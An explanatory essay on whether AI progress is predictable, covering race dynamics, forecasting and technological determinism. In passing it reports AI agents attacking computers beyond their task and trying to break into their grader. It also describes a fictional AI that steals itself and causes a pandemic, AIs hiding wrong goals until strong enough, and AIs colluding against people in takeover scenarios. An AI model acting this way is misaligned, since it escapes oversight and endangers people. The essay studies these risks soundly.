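# Is the Course of AI Development Predictable? Competition, Forecasts and the Limits of Foresight

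## What it means to call the course of AI development predictable

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, and the United States government has said it wants America to get there first. People disagree about whether anyone can predict where this is heading. Many of those who worry most about advanced AI say they cannot predict what accident will happen or in what year, but they are much more confident about how the competitors will behave in the meantime.

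*Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025), by Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, presents some parts of the course of AI development as predictable and others as hard to predict. The essay sets out how AI would most typically go wrong if it did go wrong. It describes a "powder keg" of dangers that all grow worse together: a war over AI, misuse by a state or a malicious group, a company or country that becomes too powerful, and AI that nobody controls. Hobbhahn finds it really hard to predict which of these would happen first, but is quite definite that the companies will race intensely, that none is likely to pause voluntarily, and that safeguards will always look just good enough to justify releasing the next, stronger system.

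Staff at the companies have drawn a similar contrast. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,386 of them, says it is hard to predict how much automating AI research will speed up progress. It also says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate measurable outcomes such as performance and safety, at any scale from one user's question to the state of the whole field several years ahead. The paper allows that a forecaster often does not need to foresee everything a system will do. The same could be true of forecasting an industry, depending on exactly what the forecaster claims to know and on what grounds.

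### Who is competing, and for what

The dispute centres on the frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. They compete for customers, researchers and capital, and the need for capital is the strongest pressure on them to move fast. Hobbhahn points out that each new generation of models takes more computing power than the last, so a company has to keep its present and future investors happy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a handful of firms in an outright race for market share and investors' money, and notes that Anthropic has been advertising a potential market of $30 trillion while preparing to sell shares to the public. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, puts the amount at stake at $7 trillion.

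States that race to develop AI are competing for power. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the case for the United States joining such a race. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Proponents of racing expect AGI to confer a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to let its owner dominate everyone else, and they fear what China would do with one. Donald Trump has expressed a similar view, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted in *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, The New Indian Express). The word "race" fits badly without a prize of that kind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that there is no GDP race, because a race needs a finishing line and a country that falls behind in ordinary economic growth can catch up later.

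The two contests reinforce each other. OpenAI, for example, has argued against some regulations, including rules on copyrighted material, saying they would hurt the United States in its competition with China.

### Why each competitor hurries

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios built on game theory, illustrates the mechanism with a story about two companies. NovaMind is about to launch a system that will run power grids, logistics and financial routing. Its rival, Chronos AI, is weeks from launching something similar, and regulators will probably standardise on whichever product is adopted early. Each company can delay to finish its safety work, or rush. If both delay, they split the market and their products are sounder. If only one rushes, it takes nearly the whole market, and the other's managers are blamed for being too cautious. If both rush, they split the market,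 but neither has properly checked its system.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give numbers that fit this story, with higher numbers standing for better results:

| | Chronos is careful | Chronos hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **NovaMind is careful** | NovaMind 3, Chronos 3 | NovaMind 0, Chronos 4 |
| **NovaMind hurries** | NovaMind 4, Chronos 0 | NovaMind 2, Chronos 2 |

If Chronos is careful, NovaMind gets 3 for being careful and 4 for hurrying. If Chronos hurries, NovaMind gets 0 for being careful and 2 for hurrying. NovaMind therefore does better by hurrying whatever Chronos does, and the same reasoning applies to Chronos. Both hurry and get 2, though both would get 3 if both were careful. Neither company can improve its result alone, because if it switched to care while the other hurried, it would drop from 2 to 0. A set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own strategy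 is called an equilibrium, and a game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma. The table illustrates race dynamics, the pressure on competitors to move faster and accept more risk than they would if they could all agree to slow down.

Whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma depends only on the order of the payoffs, and competition alone does not guarantee that order. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which a player earns 2.4 in a round for being unsafe against a safe rival, 2 if both are unsafe, 1 if both are safe and 0.6 for being safe alone. A player still earns more by being unsafe, whatever the rival does. But two unsafe players also earn more than two safe ones, so neither has a reason to want an agreement to be safe. Game theorists call this Deadlock. The dilemma returns only when unsafe play can leave a player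 with nothing. Over a whole race, two safe players can expect 59 points each, and two unsafe players 68 each before accounting for that risk. If unsafe play carries more than about a 13% chance of ending with nothing (1 − 59/68), both players would do better if both were safe.

The order can also fail in the opposite direction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present their table in order to reject it. They argue that a country that races to AGI greatly raises its own risk of disaster, and may not gain domination even if it wins. If each 4 in the table is replaced with a 2, NovaMind's best response to a careful Chronos is to be careful as well, so mutual care becomes an equilibrium, and mutual hurry remains one. What each company does then depends on what it expects of the other, so the outcome is much less predictable than in the original table, and promises and inspections might change it.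 Formal models of the race are richer (in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed afresh at every moment), but they too depend on what the modeller assumes about the payoffs.

### Building, caution and outcome

Someone who says that the race makes the future of AI predictable may be making any of three claims:

- The *claim about building*: competition will lead somebody to build very capable AI, whatever any one actor decides.
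- The *claim about caution*: competitors will take more risk than they would jointly choose.
- The *claim about outcome*: the result will be a catastrophe, or some other stated end state.

People tend to assert these claims together, but each can be true while the next is false.

Very capable AI could be built without a loss of caution. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks that stopping AI development is infeasible, which is close to the claim about building. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also describes a "race to the top", in which rivals copy one another's safety practices. Amodei asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and reports that those companies soon become more interested in the practice. If such forces outweighed the pressure to hurry, very capable AI would arrive on schedule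 and the claim about caution would be false. Amodei does not claim that they do, and calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". Anthropic also has an obvious interest in the idea that a leading company improves the others.

Competitors can also cut corners without causing a catastrophe. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's software agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) treats this as a grave warning but concedes that it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. How much haste contributed is a separate question, but even if it were the whole cause, the incident would support the claim about caution without settling the claim about outcome, because an industry might go through many such failures and learn from them.

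The claims are also independent in the other direction. Karpf agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, since regulation changes what is profitable. Karpf therefore accepts the claim about caution but not the claim about building. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a catastrophe from *any* team that builds superintelligence with modern methods, as they write in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, an online supplement to their book on extinction from AI. Their claim about outcome would therefore hold even if every developer were careful.

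Separating these claims makes it easier to notice when evidence for one is used to support another. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, commented that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally and that we must coordinate "to survive". The unwillingness to stop is evidence about whether AI will be built, and perhaps about how cautiously, but the claim about survival needs separate support. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions that an argument for that claim would have to answer: how hard it is to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend, whether an AI with other goals could actually overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Evidence about competitive pressure cannot answer the first two. People make a similar jump when they infer from the trillions of dollars at stake that safety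 will come second. The money is a good reason to expect somebody to build the technology. But unless unsafe products earn more, it does not show that safety will suffer, and buyers may not want an agent that attacks the wrong computers.

### Endpoint, path, date and probability

A second set of distinctions concerns what a forecaster knows. The endpoint is the state in which a process finishes, the path is the sequence of events that leads there, and the date is when the process gets there. The probability is how likely a given event is over a stated period. A person can know any of these without the others. For example, voters usually know the date of an election years ahead without knowing who will win.

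Life insurance is a familiar case of the opposite kind. An insurer knows the endpoint for every customer, which is death, but not the date or the path, which may run through heart disease or a car crash. It can still run a business because it knows the probabilities. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* for 2017 gives a newborn American boy a 0.63% chance of dying before his first birthday. If he reaches that birthday, his chance of dying in the following year is about 0.04%. Figures like these are hazard rates, which measure the chance per unit of time that something happens, given that it has not happened yet.

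The figure of 0.63% is almost no help in predicting whether one family's newborn boy will die. For 100,000 newborn boys it implies about 630 deaths, and if the deaths are independent of one another, chance will move the total by more than 50 in only about one year in twenty. The total is very regular even though individual deaths remain as unpredictable as ever. The insurer can predict the total because it has records of a huge number of similar past lives and covers so many lives at once that the chance variations cancel out.

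Neither condition holds for a catastrophe caused by AI, which nobody has yet observed and which would affect everyone at once. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that human extinction from AI has no reference class, meaning a set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a starting probability. They suggest that choosing a different set of past drivers might shift an estimate of someone's accident risk by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tried the same exercise on extinction from AGI by 2070 and got answers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the classes were chosen and combined. That range is too wide for setting an insurance premium, but Freitas Groff still takes the exercise as a non-speculative reason for concern, which is reasonable given an upper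 estimate of 1 in 6.

The claim about caution is better supported here. Firms and states have competed over dangerous technologies many times, so there are past cases to count, although whether AI developers belong among them is debatable. The payoff table adds a different kind of support, a deduction from the competitors' incentives that is as reliable as the numbers used in it. Neither kind of support applies directly to the claim about outcome.

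### Forecasts of direction and forecasts of events

A forecast of direction, such as "Competition will erode caution", describes a broad tendency without naming a particular event. A forecast of an event states what will happen and by when, as in "A frontier developer will release a model before finishing its own published safety tests, by the end of 2027". Many statements about AI fall in between. In September 2026 Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents "could be capable" of taking over the entire internet. This has a date but no probability, and if nothing happens by September 2027, readers will not know whether the worry was wrong or whether the capability existed but was not used.

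Forecasts of events have the great merit that one can mark them. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* defines as the average squared gap between forecast and result:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(f_t - o_t)^2$$

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *f* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to a new model appearing by June, 70% to a new law passing and 20% to a company announcing a pause, and only the model appears. The squared differences between *f* and *o* are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, and the score is their average, 0.18. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. This forecaster did somewhat better, but three questions are too few to show skill. With a longer record, one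 can also check calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen.

A forecast of direction can be scored only after someone has translated it into specific events, and people who agree on the direction may disagree about which events count. Forecasts of rare disasters are even harder to score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event they are asked about, but one never gives a probability below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. A judge would need roughly a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of identifying the better forecaster from their Brier scores. A long and excellent record on elections or model releases is therefore very weak evidence about whether the same person's 1% forecast for an AI catastrophe should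 be 1% or one in a million.

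## The view that competition settles which technologies get built

The claim that competition settles which technologies get built is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a course that human choices hardly alter. Scholars mostly use the label to criticize other people's views. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind and wrote a doctoral thesis on determinism, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that a department at Cornell had dismissed it as a straw man.

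Three founders of the AI company Mechanize now defend this view. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that people will invent much the same things, in much the same order and manner, whatever they choose, and that these will include AI that fully replaces human workers. Mechanize is working towards the full automation of the economy. The founders welcome this because they expect it to bring abundance and medical cures, and they end the essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. A company that is hiring has an obvious interest in telling engineers that their refusal would change nothing. The argument still needs an answer on its merits, because much of it is right.

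### From the tech tree to full automation

The argument begins with the fact that inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope until people could grind lenses, or light a house with electricity until people could generate it. Barnett and colleagues call these dependencies the tech tree, and say that people discover it rather than design it.

Part of their evidence is that inventors who know nothing of each other have made the same invention at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found that they could make aluminium by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone on 14 February 1876, the same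 day that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical design.

Societies without contact converge too. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and Europeans had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigated farmland, cities with street grids, money, the number zero, standing armies and officials who collected taxes. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

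If this is right, people will find out how to build very capable AI, but they might still decline to build it. The essay argues against that possibility by looking at past attempts to restrict technologies. Governments have held back nuclear power, and the essay's explanation is that coal, oil, gas and hydroelectricity do the same job about as well and nearly as cheaply. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries developed them despite international efforts to limit their spread. Catholic monarchies failed to control the printing press, Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery at home, and an American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years. The essay concludes that prevention fails when a technology offers a quick, overwhelming advantage that nothing else supplies.

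They argue that AI meets that description because a machine could in principle perform any task, and a country without AI would soon fall far behind. The last step of the argument rules out a compromise in which AI only assists people. Someone using a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. The same comparison applies to nearly every job, so they expect AI that replaces workers to beat AI that assists them nearly everywhere.

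### How quickly discovery follows

William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 cases of simultaneous invention in 1922, and the sociologist Robert Merton later built a theory on them. In a 1961 passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton calls discoveries made only once "residual cases" and proposes that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiple. Henry Cavendish, for instance, left many findings unpublished, and other scientists rediscovered them.

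Barnett and colleagues quote Merton in support of their thesis, but his version has a condition that theirs lacks. Merton (1963) says in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools exist *and* an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. He adds that lists of multiple discoveries usually omit the people who tried and failed, so nobody knows how many investigators a given problem needs. If funders supported only one or two teams, the discovery might be "anything but inevitable" for some time.

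One can put rough numbers on this. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, a chapter of the book *What Technology Wants*, reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton gathered 1,546 cases of multiple discovery and counted how many had two discoverers, how many had three, and so on. The counts fit a Poisson distribution, the pattern that appears when many people each have a small chance of success. Kelly takes this as a sign that discoverers are interchangeable, which seems fair. But in a Poisson distribution some discoveries have no discoverer at all. If the average number of independent discoverers in some period is μ, the chance that nobody succeeds in that period is

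$$P(0) = e^{-\mu}$$

The discovery fails to appear 37% of the time when the average number of discoverers is one, and 5% of the time when the average is three. The formula also shows how a discovery can be certain in the long run and still be easy to postpone. Suppose the present effort on a problem yields a discoverer every two years on average. If that effort falls to a tenth, and the rate falls in proportion, the expected wait becomes twenty years, though somebody will still make the discovery given unlimited time.

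An article in Asterisk describes a project to map more than 1,550 technologies and the links between them. It supports the view that inventions depend on earlier ones, and it also includes some inventions that came very late. Water clocks are at least 3,500 years old and blown glass about 2,000, yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, some decades after Europeans had built mechanical clocks. The hourglass may have come so late because hardly anyone was looking for one.

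Many people are looking for very capable AI, and competition strengthens the case by supplying the attention that Merton's theory requires. Dafoe gives another reason to expect short waits in this field. Important ideas about neural networks came long before computers were cheap enough to make them useful, and once computing is cheap, any PhD student can try the experiment. A breakthrough therefore cannot come much before the computing power it needs, and is unlikely to come much after. Barnett and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power for GPT-4 first existed around 2020; OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

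### What remains open after the discovery

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that someone will invent a technology soon after it becomes possible, if enough people are trying. It is much weaker evidence about who will invent it, what form it will take, how safe it will be or how fast anyone will deploy it.

Which inventor comes first can be nearly random. Kelly writes that Gray's telephone filing reached the patent office three hours before Bell's, whereas Barnett and colleagues write that Bell's was the fifth filing of the day and Gray's the thirty-ninth. Kelly considers only the general idea of a technology inevitable, not its specific form. The electric light bulb was inevitable, in Kelly's view, but a coil of tungsten in an oval bulb was not, and the 23 people who made incandescent bulbs before Edison used different filaments, wires and bases. Few buyers of light bulbs had reason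 to worry about such details, but in an AI system the corresponding details include whether it pursues the goals its makers intended and who can switch it off.

The closest historical parallel to a race for AI is the wartime race to harness nuclear energy. The physicist Spencer Weart, whose work Kelly describes, found that six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States had independently derived the four-factor formula, used to calculate the critical mass for a chain reaction. Four teams mostly ignored it as mere theory. Two used it in their experiments, and one of those made the bomb. The formula was about as inevitable as a discovery can be, but an observer who knew that six teams would find it could not have inferred which country would have a bomb in 1945.

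The evidence from isolated societies also has problems. Kelly compared the order in which 53 prehistoric inventions appeared in different parts of the world. The correlation was 0.93 across three regions (Africa, western Eurasia, and East Asia with Australia) and 0.85 with the Americas included, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the archaeologist John Troeng, who compiled the list, had included only inventions that arose separately in all of the first three regions, so a technology invented in only one of them could not lower the correlation. Only 22 of the 53 also appeared in the Americas. Some inventions also had to come before others, since a toolmaker has to master blades before making an axe.

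In *Technocalvinism*, Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, challenges the Aztec example. The title compares the Mechanize view to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before birth who will be saved. Barnett and colleagues count the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations made independently. The peoples of Mesoamerica did have the wheel and put it on toys, but for centuries they did not put it to its most obvious use, on carts. The Maya had paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long, and carried goods along them without wheels. Some historians blame the lack of suitable draught animals, but Drago replies that people can push wheelbarrows.

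### Selection by military and economic competition

Adopting a technology is a separate event from discovering it and needs its own explanation. Dafoe offers the best one available. He answers the old objection to determinism, that technology merely opens a door, by saying that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Any group may ignore a new technology, but if one group adopts it and gains an advantage, the others must eventually adopt it too or lose their resources to that group.

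In this theory, people have real choice at small scales and less at large ones. A few people can live or build more or less as they like. If they want their way of life to spread, they need resources, which exposes them to economic competition, and over centuries they also have to survive military threats from their neighbours. Dafoe thinks this explains why historians who study individual decisions tend to find free choice while those who study millennia tend to find trends. On this view, both can be right, because individual choices can shape particular events even when competition determines the long-term trend.

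Dafoe's main example is Japan. By Dafoe's account, the Tokugawa government gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. The arrangement lasted roughly 200 years. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships, demonstrated their guns and promised to return with more ships. Within about 15 years, a revolution had brought to power a government determined to learn everything it could from the West.

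Japan illustrates both the mechanism and the conditions it depends on. Somebody has to adopt the technology first, the technology has to help win wars or markets, and the adopter has to be able to reach the others. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer for 80,000 Hours, suggests that a state on the Asian steppe could never have held out as long as Japan did as an island. Competitive pressure can also weaken. Dafoe observes that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era and that the world shares more of a culture than it did a century ago, although appeals to national security still move governments.

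AI companies sell into the same markets and can deliver their products across oceans in seconds, so an AI equivalent of Tokugawa Japan would probably not last long. But one condition is still unmet, because nobody yet has AI that can do every job and so no country is losing ground to a rival that has it. Competitors are pursuing it because they expect somebody else to get there. That expectation is easier to change than the military threat Japan faced when foreign steamships arrived, at least if the competitors can check what the others are doing.

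### Whether human cloning refutes the thesis

Barnett and colleagues admit that human cloning looks like a genuine counterexample to their thesis, since by their estimate it has been feasible for about a generation and nobody has developed it. They dismiss it because, they argue, cloning would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. Drago objects that the thesis has become unfalsifiable, because its defenders can infer whether a technology offered a decisive advantage from whether people built it.

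This complaint dismisses the cloning exemption too quickly. A clone takes some twenty years to grow up, and anyone can work that out without knowing whether governments banned cloning or whether the ban held, so the exemption is more than an excuse made up after the event. But the essay's claim cannot be tested, because it sets no date by which a suppressed technology has to appear. A ban that has lasted thirty years, or three hundred, still counts as a delay. A testable version would specify in advance how large and how fast the advantage must be, and how long a ban could last. One example is that no ban on a technology that would double a country's growth rate within ten years will hold for more than twenty years.

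Exempting nuclear power and cloning also leaves the essay with less evidence. In most of the remaining cases, somebody already had the technology and a government tried to stop it spreading. Printers were already printing when monarchs began to license them, and anyone with encryption software could copy it for almost nothing. These cases suggest that AI which can do every job would be hard to contain once somebody had built it. They are weaker evidence about whether a few governments could prevent the first such system, which would need an enormous amount of computing power. The wider record of bans and restraint is also more mixed than the essay's list.

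Drago's stronger point is that whether a technology is irreplaceable depends partly on what people chose to develop earlier. For a long time nothing could match fossil fuels on cost, but governments and investors paid for renewable energy while it was still uncompetitive, and it now competes. Drago hopes a similar market will develop for AI systems that help people with a task instead of taking it over, bought by the many workers who want to stay employed. Drago thinks these systems could compete for a long time wherever full automation still performs badly. The room-cleaning example is a reason to doubt this, since an assistant that needs a person present will lose on cost wherever the person's time is the bottleneck and the robot works well enough.

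### Accidents and coordination

Some critics object that history depends on accidents. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Another officer might have reported an attack, which could have led to nuclear war. If single decisions can matter that much, they argue, many of them over centuries should make the possible histories of technology diverge instead of reaching the same outcome.

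Petrov's decision is weak evidence against the claim that competition settles which technologies get built. It had no bearing on whether nuclear weapons existed, and people invented agriculture about six separate times despite the accidents of prehistory. His decision is much stronger evidence against the claim about outcome, because two worlds with the same missiles could differ in whether they had a nuclear war.

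A more serious objection is that competition itself could change. Barnett and colleagues reason from a past in which rival groups could rarely make binding agreements, and they assume that the future will be the same. But people have also developed their ability to act together, through courts, treaties and inspections, and they may develop it further. A civilisation that could make joint decisions could choose not to pursue a branch of the tech tree, much as a company can drop a product. Dafoe thinks AI might help. Negotiators often hold back because bargaining reveals their secrets. Each side could instead send an AI delegate to a sealed negotiation that reveals only the deal, or that there is none. Google DeepMind has also tested a language model called the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements of common ground from people's political views, and reported that it did this better than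 human mediators.

Dafoe also gives reasons why AI systems might cooperate badly. They may have stranger goals than people do and be harder for one another to understand. Better coordination would also have to arrive before the technology it is supposed to govern, and we cannot be sure from history that it will. On present evidence, determinists have the stronger argument about the next few years, though not about the next few centuries.

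### What a delay would be worth

Barnett and colleagues concede that people can delay a technology, but they see little value in delay because they think the eventual outcome is the same. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply from a writer who also accepts a good deal of technological determinism, disputes this inference. It argues that Britain was always going to lose its empire, but that Canada and Australia left slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. The writer expects a highly automated economy and worries that hurrying towards it leaves less time to prepare.

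The order in which technologies arrive can matter as much as how fast they arrive. Drago argues that tools which assist workers have to come early, while most people still earn wages and can pay for them. If automation comes first, the people who would have bought these tools may no longer be able to afford them. A delay of a few years at the right moment could therefore change the outcome as well as its timing.

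Barnett and colleagues are right to count the harm done by delay. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent half of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year from the day it arrived, which is a generous assumption. A five-year delay would then result in 150 million deaths that AI would have prevented. If the delay also lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by two percentage points, it would save an expected 160 million of the 8 billion people now alive, before counting any later generation. On these assumptions, the break-even point is a reduction of just under two points. The essay does not estimate the risk or how far a delay would reduce it, so its conclusion that faster is better does not follow from its argument that the technology is inevitable.

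Whether a delay reduces the risk depends on what people do with the time. If safety research slows down too, the delay only gives the rest of society time to adapt. Dafoe's example of a better order of development is the seatbelt, which could have been invented before the car. Dafoe supports such efforts but doubts that they achieve as much as they seem to, because the market would have produced some of the same work anyway. Safety researchers helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Dafoe suggests that without them companies might have had it about two years later, since an assistant that ignores what its users want is a bad product. Extra effort is therefore most useful on problems that customers do not yet notice, such as an AI system that conceals its aims. Dafoe also points out that choosing a better order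 takes a lot of foresight, because somebody has to identify two technical paths that would both work and then predict the consequences of each.

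## The view that the end can be foreseen but not the path

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think they can predict how things will end if competition leads somebody to build very capable AI, even without knowing who will build it, when, or what events will follow. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is about superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. They argue that if any group builds one with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They also expect somebody to build it unless governments agree to stop all such work, and they want governments to do so.

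### Hard calls and easy calls

Yudkowsky and Soares divide forecasts into hard calls and easy calls, and say they attempt only the easy ones. Quirk quotes their explanation of the difference in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* Nobody knows how a person will choose the numbers on a lottery ticket or which numbers will come up, but it is very safe to predict that the ticket will lose. Similarly, nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will go in a glass of hot water, but the cube will melt.

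In both examples the forecaster groups a vast number of possible paths by outcome and finds that nearly all of them lead to the same one. If a lottery draws six numbers from 49, only one of the 13,983,816 combinations wins the jackpot. Counting works here because every combination is equally likely to be drawn. It can mislead when the outcome isn't left to chance. Most arrangements of letters are nonsense, but most books contain sentences because writers choose their words.

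The date of a new technology is hard to predict. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares recall that the physicist Leo Szilard warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first one would be ready in six years. Forecasts of AI have also changed a great deal. In 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first truly general AI in 2049. A year later they expected it in 2037, and a year after that in 2033.

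The sequence of events is also hard to predict. A third of the book tells the story of Sable, a fictional AI that steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and eventually covers the Earth with power plants. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Resources for Part II* that the story is not a prediction, because the chance of a whole story coming true falls quickly as steps are added. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance of happening, given the steps before it, the chance that all ten happen is only 11%. They consider the end more predictable because many other stories lead to it.

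That is right only if the other stories do not depend on a step that people could block. Kraus (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Sable relies heavily on other people's carelessness. Its developer and the biology laboratories it uses have poor security, and researchers carry on after it starts thinking in a language they cannot read. If most routes to a takeover require a stolen copy of the AI, better security would block many of them at once.

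Quirk searched the book for the phrase "easy call" and found it applied to forecasts with very different support. One is that future chess programs would not throw away their queens, and another is that superintelligence will leave no human survivors. Quirk accepts that AI will greatly exceed human minds and could defeat us, but is less sure that it would decide to. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that easy calls can fail. Anyone would have predicted that Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant whose plane broke up in the air in 1972, would die in the crash, but she survived.

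### What the chess example needs

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of a predictable end with an unpredictable path is a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they note that predicting all its moves would require being at least as good at chess, but anyone can predict that it will win.

It is possible to predict who will win a chess game without predicting the moves, even though the moves determine the result. Suppose a club player guesses each of Stockfish's moves and plays the game out on paper. The guesses are only as good as the club player, so the imagined game looks roughly even. The club player should still expect Stockfish to win, because its record is a good reason to think that its move will be better wherever it differs from the guess. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning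 to an AI acting in the real world. They argue that the smarter it is, the harder its actions are to predict, but the more safely we can predict that it will achieve whatever goal it is pursuing.

Chess players start with equal forces, and the result depends on that starting position as well as on skill. A grandmaster who gives away enough pieces before the game can lose to a beginner. Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power, and that by the time anyone builds a superintelligence, billions of other capable AI agents may exist, some of which people could use to watch it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that those agents might cooperate with one another and exclude people, since nobody would know how to steer any of them well enough. Kraus thinks people might prevent this even with imperfect control.

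Stockfish's programmers also gave it a goal that everyone knows. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review* quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's view that the preferences of a mature AI are "practically impossible to predict". If so, the chess example supports only the forecast that a superintelligence will achieve its goals, whatever they are. To conclude that everyone will die, Yudkowsky and Soares also need the premise that people would survive under hardly any of the goals it could have. Mowshowitz summarises their reasons: machines could replace anything useful that people do, an AI could find better uses for the matter we are made of, and people might build a rival superintelligence.

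This is the lottery argument applied to goals, and it works only if training picks goals roughly as a lottery picks numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares's evidence that training is unreliable comes from evolution. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for reproducing, but produced people who love ice cream and use birth control. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that evolution could adjust only the genome, which contains none of what a person learns in life, whereas gradient descent, the method that trains AI, adjusts every connection in the network. They compare training to upbringing, since a child from a culture where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

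Finer control helps with behaviour that trainers can observe. But many goals could produce the same good behaviour during training, and trainers who look only at behaviour cannot tell them apart. They therefore cannot be sure how an AI would act once it had options that nobody had tested, which makes it hard to treat either disaster or safety as an easy call.

Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would not get a second try, unlike someone who loses a chess game to Stockfish. In their view, engineers can correct a misbehaving AI only until it becomes capable of killing everyone, so methods tested only on weaker systems must work the first time. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp division. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but cannot take over the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar middle stage in which developers can find and fix faults.

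Gradual progress would help, but there would still be a first AI that was able to win, and the stage before it would be useful only if the weaker AIs' faults were visible. S.K. cites a scenario called *AI 2027* in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, in which one generation of AI acquires the wrong goals and its developer does not notice because nobody can read the AI's reasoning. The scenario is invented, but it illustrates a real problem, since an AI that behaved well only because it was too weak to win would pass every test until it was strong enough.

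### Selection among competing AIs

Competition between developers plays little part in that argument, since Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same end even if the developer is careful. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes how competition itself could lead to a bad end, without any single AI having to defeat everyone else.

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, defends forecasts about advanced AI against the common objection that nobody yet knows how engineers will build it. He points out that astronomers predicted eclipses before anyone fully understood gravity, and that biologists had a theory of evolution long before they knew about DNA. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. AI agents will probably meet these conditions, because companies want different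 agents for different jobs, build new versions from old ones, and copy whatever sells.

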